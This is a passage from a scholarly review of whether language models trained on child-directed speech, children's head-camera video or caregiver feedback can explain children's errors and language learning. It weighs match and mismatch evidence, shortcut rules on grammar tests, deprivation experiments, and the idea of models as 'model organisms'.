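Children also see what people are talking about, so a model may need **video from a child's point of view**. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of recordings from head cameras worn by young children. On a test with two options per question, the models scored 54 and 50 percent, compared with 67 and 62 percent for the same designs trained on captioned photographs.

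Lin and colleagues attribute this to how loosely parents' speech relates to what the camera shows. On a scale from 0 to 1, the match between words and pictures was 0.92 for the captioned photographs and 0.01 for the children's video. They checked this by mixing up the captions, and scores fell as the share of wrong captions increased. But even with three quarters of the captions wrong, the better design scored 61 percent, well above its result on the video. So either the speech in the video matches the pictures even less well than those captions did, or the video is hard to learn from for other reasons, such as short utterances, which average five words.

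Most of these results concern accuracy, but Lin and colleagues also compared the models with people on DevBench and report the same overall trend. Models trained on children's own view of the world were less humanlike than models trained on captioned photographs. This suggests that realistic input is not enough without a learner that can use it. Unlike these models, infants can follow an adult's gaze or pointing finger and connect a word with something that happened a moment earlier.

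The last attempt adds **feedback from caregivers**. Parents rarely correct grammar, but they respond differently to different utterances. In *Which Forms of Caregiver Feedback Support Grammar Learning?*, Liu, Schweitzer and Fourtassi (2026) first trained small models on up to 10 million words of speech to children. They then used CHILDES conversations to train other models to predict how a caregiver would respond to an utterance, and rewarded the small models for producing sentences likely to get a certain response. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the probability that a generated sentence was grammatical.

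| Response that the model learned to seek | After 1 million words | After 10 million words |
|---|---|---|
| The caregiver reuses the child's sentence structure | +7.7 | +6.0 |
| The caregiver doesn't ask for clarification ("what?") | +5.0 | +3.1 |
| The caregiver responds with warmth | −3.8 | −3.1 |
| The caregiver stays on the child's topic | −9.2 | −6.1 |

The benefit of reused structure makes sense if parents are more likely to echo a well-formed sentence. For example, they may answer "I eat" with "Mommy eats too". Staying on topic may have had the opposite effect because parents also stay on topic when they rephrase a child's mistake, so the model received a reward for the mistake.

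None of the four kinds of feedback reliably improved the models' choices between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The models may have learned to stick to safer sentences without learning any new grammar. The team also measured features such as sentence length and vocabulary variety, but left comparing the models' errors with children's for future work. That comparison matters because rewards act on the errors a learner makes. If feedback helps children in the same way, it should remove errors such as "he go" from the models' output in roughly the order that children stop making them.

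## What would a match show about children?

When a model makes the same errors as children, researchers may conclude that it works the way children do, that exposure to language is enough to cause the errors, or that the model can predict what other children will get wrong. A match is much stronger evidence for the last conclusion than for the first. A mismatch alone seldom shows that the model is wrong.

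### From matching errors to a shared mechanism

The argument for a shared mechanism usually starts from the premise, which few researchers state, that if a model behaves as people do, it also works as they do. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, found this reasoning in research comparing neural networks with the brain. They argue that if a model works as people do, it will behave as they do, but the reverse doesn't follow. Logicians call this mistake affirming the consequent.

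Two systems can produce the same output by different mechanisms. Guest and Martin give the example of two mantelpiece clocks that look identical, one with clockwork inside and the other with a microchip. Both tell the time, but opening the digital one won't teach you how the clockwork one keeps it. Similarly, the two subtraction bugs follow different procedures but both turn 52 − 27 into 35.

This doesn't make a match worthless. Scientists seldom prove theories by deduction, and Guest and Martin say that they don't recommend deductive rules for inductive problems. A match can still make a shared mechanism more likely. How much more depends on how often a model with a different mechanism would also match:

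$$\frac{P(\text{shared} \mid \text{match})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{match})} = \frac{P(\text{shared})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{match} \mid \text{shared})}{P(\text{match} \mid \text{different})}$$

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a model shares children's mechanism, and that a model with that mechanism would match children 90 percent of the time. If a model with a different mechanism would match them 60 percent of the time, a match raises the probability of a shared mechanism from 20 percent to only 27 percent. If a model with a different mechanism would match them only 10 percent of the time, a match raises that probability to 69 percent.

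Psychologists had this problem long before language models. Roberts and Pashler (2000) argue in *How persuasive is a good fit?* that a close fit to the data is weak evidence for a theory by itself. Readers need to know how flexible the theory is, how much the data vary, and whether the theory could have fitted any plausible result. They found no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. In *Strong theory testing using the prior predictive and the data prior*, Vanpaemel (2020) restates their point that a theory gains strong support only by surviving a test it might plausibly have failed.

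Researchers can choose the language model, the checkpoint, the prompt and the scoring method, which gives them many chances to find a childlike result. If each of 20 independent analyses has a 5 percent chance of looking childlike by luck, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one will. Real analyses overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but chance is still a concern in the "writed" experiment, where the clearest U-shaped curve came from one verb class out of eight. The test of Barak and colleagues' model of the bare-form stage was stronger, because two of the model's three versions failed to produce the children's errors.

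### Simple rules can pass the tests

Very simple models often do well on grammar tests. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) trained 5-gram models, which predict each word from the four before it, on speech from CHILDES. One version used words and another used only parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb". The researchers compared both with a version of BabyBERTa trained on the same speech.

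On Zorro, a grammar test with a child's vocabulary, at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa on 11 of 23 kinds of sentence pair. The same was true for about a third of the 67 kinds on BLiMP. BabyBERTa still did better on average, scoring 79 percent on Zorro compared with 63 percent for the word-based 5-gram model.

The team also wrote rules by hand. One set of Zorro pairs tests whether a model rejects questions like "Who did she hug him after meeting?" A rule that chooses the sentence whose third-last word is "the" gets every pair right. Rules of this kind scored 94 percent on Zorro and 84 percent on BLiMP, close to the 86 percent of the best small language model in Bazin and colleagues' review. The researchers could study the tests before writing the rules, so the rules aren't a theory of language, but they show that a high score doesn't require grammar.

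Sentences from a linguistics journal and a textbook were harder for every model. On these sentences, a model that uses only the previous two words did about as well as BabyBERTa under one scoring method, though it had the advantage of training on 100 million words, compared with about 5 million for BabyBERTa's child-speech version. People's ratings of eight sentences with the same structure also varied less than any neural model's scores did, so word choice affected the models' scores more than people's ratings.

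*How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) accepts that models sometimes rely on shortcuts, but cites better evidence that they also learn structure. Ahuja and colleagues trained networks on text in which every subject was right next to its verb. The networks could have learned that a verb agrees with the nearest noun, which fits such text perfectly, but they preferred "The key to the cabinets is on the table" to the version with "are". Roberts and Pashler ask for this kind of test, because the nearest-noun rule predicts the opposite result.

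Another weakness of BLiMP as a test of childlike learning is that its standard comes from adults. Vázquez Martínez and Yang (2026) point out in *Measuring Form and Function in Language Models* that young children can't reliably judge whether a sentence is grammatical. They instead used speech recorded from 12 children aged two to three. Wherever a child had said "the" or "a" before a noun, they gave a model the conversation up to that point and measured the probability of each article.

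They then ran two tests on 45 models. The first checked whether a model combines "the" and "a" with nouns as freely as a productive grammar would. The second measured how often speakers change the article when they repeat a noun the other speaker has just used. For example, when a mother asks "Have you ever had an itch?" and the child answers "That's the itch over there", the child has switched from "an" to "the". Children switched 22.6 percent of the time, and adults talking to each other 21.5 percent.

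Thirty models passed the test of free combination, but only two of them also passed the other test. One of the two was trained on 100 million words and the other on 30 billion. Two models that were trained on about 10 million words, roughly what such children have heard, switched about 43 percent of the time, as if the conversation had no effect on their output.

One larger model matched the child's choice of article 90 percent of the time but still failed the switching test. A rule that always gave each noun the article the child used most often with it would have matched 83 percent of the time, so the model's 90 percent is less impressive than it sounds. The model also failed only narrowly, with a switching rate of 24.7 percent, compared with 23.9 percent for one of the models that passed.

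### What a deprived model can prove

A better argument for using language models to study children doesn't depend on a shared learning mechanism. Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, propose removing something that children supposedly need and testing whether a model learns without it. For example, researchers could delete from the training data every sentence with three levels of embedding, such as "I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives". If the model still classifies "live" as wrong in place of "lives", it did not need to see such sentences. The result probably applies to children too, provided the model has no other advantage over them.

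Warstadt and Bowman consider a model's success more informative than its failure. A text-only model has no body, no one to talk to and no tone of voice to listen to. If it succeeds without these things, a child who has them should be able to as well, assuming that having them only helps. If it fails, their absence may be the reason. Researchers can remove a model's advantages, such as its huge training text, much more easily than they can give it the advantages a child has.

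Vázquez Martínez and colleagues object that success means little if a model can pass the test by a shortcut. This is a serious objection to the usual grammar tests, but it doesn't undermine the logic of the deprivation experiment. Researchers could address it by using a test on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

If a model with no built-in grammar produces "goed" after training only on the language a child hears, then exposure can cause the error in that kind of learner, but children may still say "goed" for another reason. Warstadt and Bowman note that an ability may be innate even if children could have learned it, since a child born with useful knowledge has a head start.

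*On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) quotes several papers that treat a network's success as possible evidence against innate constraints. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) separates two claims that people often confuse. The stronger claim is that no statistical learner could master grammar without built-in grammatical knowledge, and large models are evidence against it. The weaker claim concerns what children can learn from the language they actually hear. It is still unknown whether models can learn grammar as efficiently as children from the same input.

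The results so far do not settle the question. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, after training on 10 million words, scored 65 percent on a test of the constructions that linguists usually cite as evidence for innate grammar, where guessing would score 50 percent. Models also have trouble with binding, the rules about which noun a word like "himself" can refer to. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) reports that models did better than chance on binding after about 10 million words, as four-year-olds do, but leveled off at about 75 percent even with 100 million words. Children reach 90 percent by age six.

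Either children's input contains structure that these models can't use, or children bring something to the task that the models lack. Bazin and colleagues seem right to conclude that current models don't settle whether children can learn syntax without language-specific constraints. Futrell and Mahowald add that networks with built-in grammatical structure learn somewhat more efficiently, but still far less efficiently than children, so what the models lack may be something other than grammar.

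Researchers can strengthen a claim about exposure by changing the exposure and predicting how the errors will change. *Manipulating language models' training data to study syntactic constraint learning* (2024) describes full control of the training text as the main advantage of models over children. It also warns that if another language model writes the altered sentences, the results may reflect that model's language patterns rather than those of human speakers.

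### Is prediction enough?

Shah and Varma avoid most of these difficulties by requiring only that a model predict what people do. They argue that each task a model succeeds on is a reason to trust it on the next, and that researchers can then use its behavior on new problems to find candidate theories, much as drug researchers screen compounds.

This standard is sensible for many purposes. A textbook publisher who wants to know which of two wordings is harder doesn't need to know why. But a model's success on some tasks justifies confidence only on similar tasks. Most models in Opedal and colleagues' study shared children's trouble with wording and comparisons, but they would have misled anyone who used them to predict whether children find carrying hard.

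Mechanisms also matter when someone tries to change the behavior. Suppose a model writes 35 for 52 − 27 because it subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column (the smaller-from-larger bug), while a pupil borrows but forgets to take one from the tens. The model predicts her answer, but a lesson on which digit to subtract would correct only the model's error.

Shah and Varma themselves list further risks. An apparent sequence of developmental stages may come from the order of the training text. Researchers also tend to test one ability at a time, although people who do well on one ability tend to do well on others. A model could match the average child on ten tests without reproducing this correlation.

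### Language models as model organisms

Biologists study rats partly because they can't operate on people for research. Trott's blog post *Should psycholinguists use LLMs as "model organisms"?* considers giving language models the same role, since no other animal has anything directly comparable to human language. Researchers can record every unit in a network, switch some off and see what changes. They can also use a text-only model as a baseline for how much of people's behavior could be explained by language statistics alone. The comparison is limited because a model's text comes already divided into pieces, while an infant has to find the words in a stream of sound.

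The comparison with rats is imperfect because a rat's visual system resembles ours through shared ancestry, and a language model has no such connection to a child. Futrell and Mahowald offer a different reason to expect a resemblance, Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins's Contravariance Principle, which holds that the harder a problem is, the fewer solutions it has. There are many ways to sort a list of numbers, so two sorting programs may have little in common. Vision is much harder, and networks that engineers trained to recognize objects developed edge detectors like those in the brain. Futrell and Mahowald expect something similar for language.

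This is the best argument for expecting a shared mechanism, but it applies to what models and people do well. Children make errors when they have only partly learned English, and there are many ways to have partly learned it, though there may be only a few ways to master it. The principle therefore supports arguments from errors less than arguments from success. It doesn't support arguments from a match on an easy test, such as one that a rule about the third-last word can solve.

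The journal that published Futrell and Mahowald's article also published 25 commentaries on it. In *Are language models models?*, Resnik assesses their claim at three levels of analysis proposed by the vision scientist David Marr. Resnik calls the claim clearly false at the level of a system's physical machinery, poorly motivated at the level of the procedure it carries out and problematic at the level of the problem it solves, and concludes that language models are good tools but not cognitive models. In *LLMs are not children*, Lidz and Howitt argue that language models explain the course of children's language learning less well than formal linguistic theory does.

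Futrell and Mahowald's response, *You can’t fight in here! This is BBS!*, rejects the String Statistics Strawman, the idea that language models can't be competent or interesting because they are statistical, like their much simpler predecessors. This answers people who dismiss language models altogether, but Lidz and Howitt's objection is about children. The original article had already conceded that models need far more language than children do and follow a different path. In slides from January 2026, Futrell describes models as systems to compare with people, not as replacements or proxies for models of human cognition. That position is easier to defend, and it means a difference between models and people can be as useful as a match.

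### When a mismatch counts against a model

If a correct model must behave as people do, a mismatch should show that the model is incorrect. Guest and Martin observe that researchers rarely accept this. An image network may classify a panda as a gibbon after the photograph is changed in ways people can't see. Researchers then tend to adjust the network or its training, though they would have counted a match in its favor.

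Sometimes they are right to look elsewhere for the fault. Robinson, Williams and colleagues, in *A case study on the challenges of theory testing in psychology*, imagine testing whether coffee makes people alert by having them play a game. If coffee makes some players jittery and their scores fall, the theory may be fine and the game a poor measure of alertness. A comparison between a model and children depends on similar assumptions:

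$$\text{right mechanism} + \text{right input} + \text{right linking hypothesis} + \text{sound child data} \Rightarrow \text{match}$$

A mismatch shows that at least one item on the left is wrong. Suppose a researcher gives the model's mechanism a 50 percent chance of being right and each of the other three items a 90 percent chance. Suppose also that a model with the right mechanism matches if and only if the other three items are right, and that a model with the wrong mechanism fails to match 80 percent of the time. A mismatch then lowers the probability that the mechanism is right from 50 percent to 25 percent. If the researcher gives each of the other three items only a 60 percent chance, a mismatch lowers that probability only to 49.5 percent.

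Studies comparing models with people have run into three problems. The networks that made unchildlike errors on Arabic plurals had learned their nouns from newspapers. Surprisal predicts less rereading than people actually do. Average error rates can hide the short periods when a child often says "goed".

Researchers can find the fault by changing one of these at a time. By this standard, the steady pace at which models learn words is a fairly strong mismatch, because it persisted after changes to both the training text and the child data, though the linking hypothesis is still in doubt.

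A mismatch also counts against only the model tested, not against every neural network. *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* (Golan, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes networks as a language for expressing hypotheses. This is reasonable, but if researchers respond to every failure by building another network, no result can count against the approach. Researchers can avoid this by stating in advance which property they are testing, such as learning from text alone, and then varying everything else.

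A mismatch can be informative even when nobody thinks the model is a good copy of a person. People who start a second language late usually learn it less well, possibly because experience with their first language interferes. *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* (2024) reports that, late in learning, models remained far more flexible than people. The paper describes this as strong evidence that experience alone need not cause the human difficulty, but only weak evidence that an innate mechanism does.

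### The evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The model predicts which problems children will get wrong | Predictions recorded before children try new problems of the same type | A simple measure, such as problem length, predicts as well |
| Exposure to language can produce the error | A model trained on no more language than a child hears, with the error itself removed from the text, makes the error at a similar stage and rate | The error also appears on forms that children get right, or depends on one scoring method |
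| Children don't need a particular constraint or kind of input | A model without it succeeds, has no other advantage over children, and takes a test that shortcuts fail | A simple rule or 5-gram model also succeeds |
| Children do need it | Models with all of a child's other advantages fail without it and succeed with it | The models lacked something else that children have, such as sight or conversation |
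| The model shares children's mechanism | The model matches children where rival mechanisms predict different errors, responds to teaching or changed input as they do, and makes the errors because of the proposed process inside it | A model with a different mechanism fits equally well |
| The model has the wrong mechanism | The mismatch remains when researchers change the input, the linking hypothesis and the child data | Changing one of these removes the mismatch |
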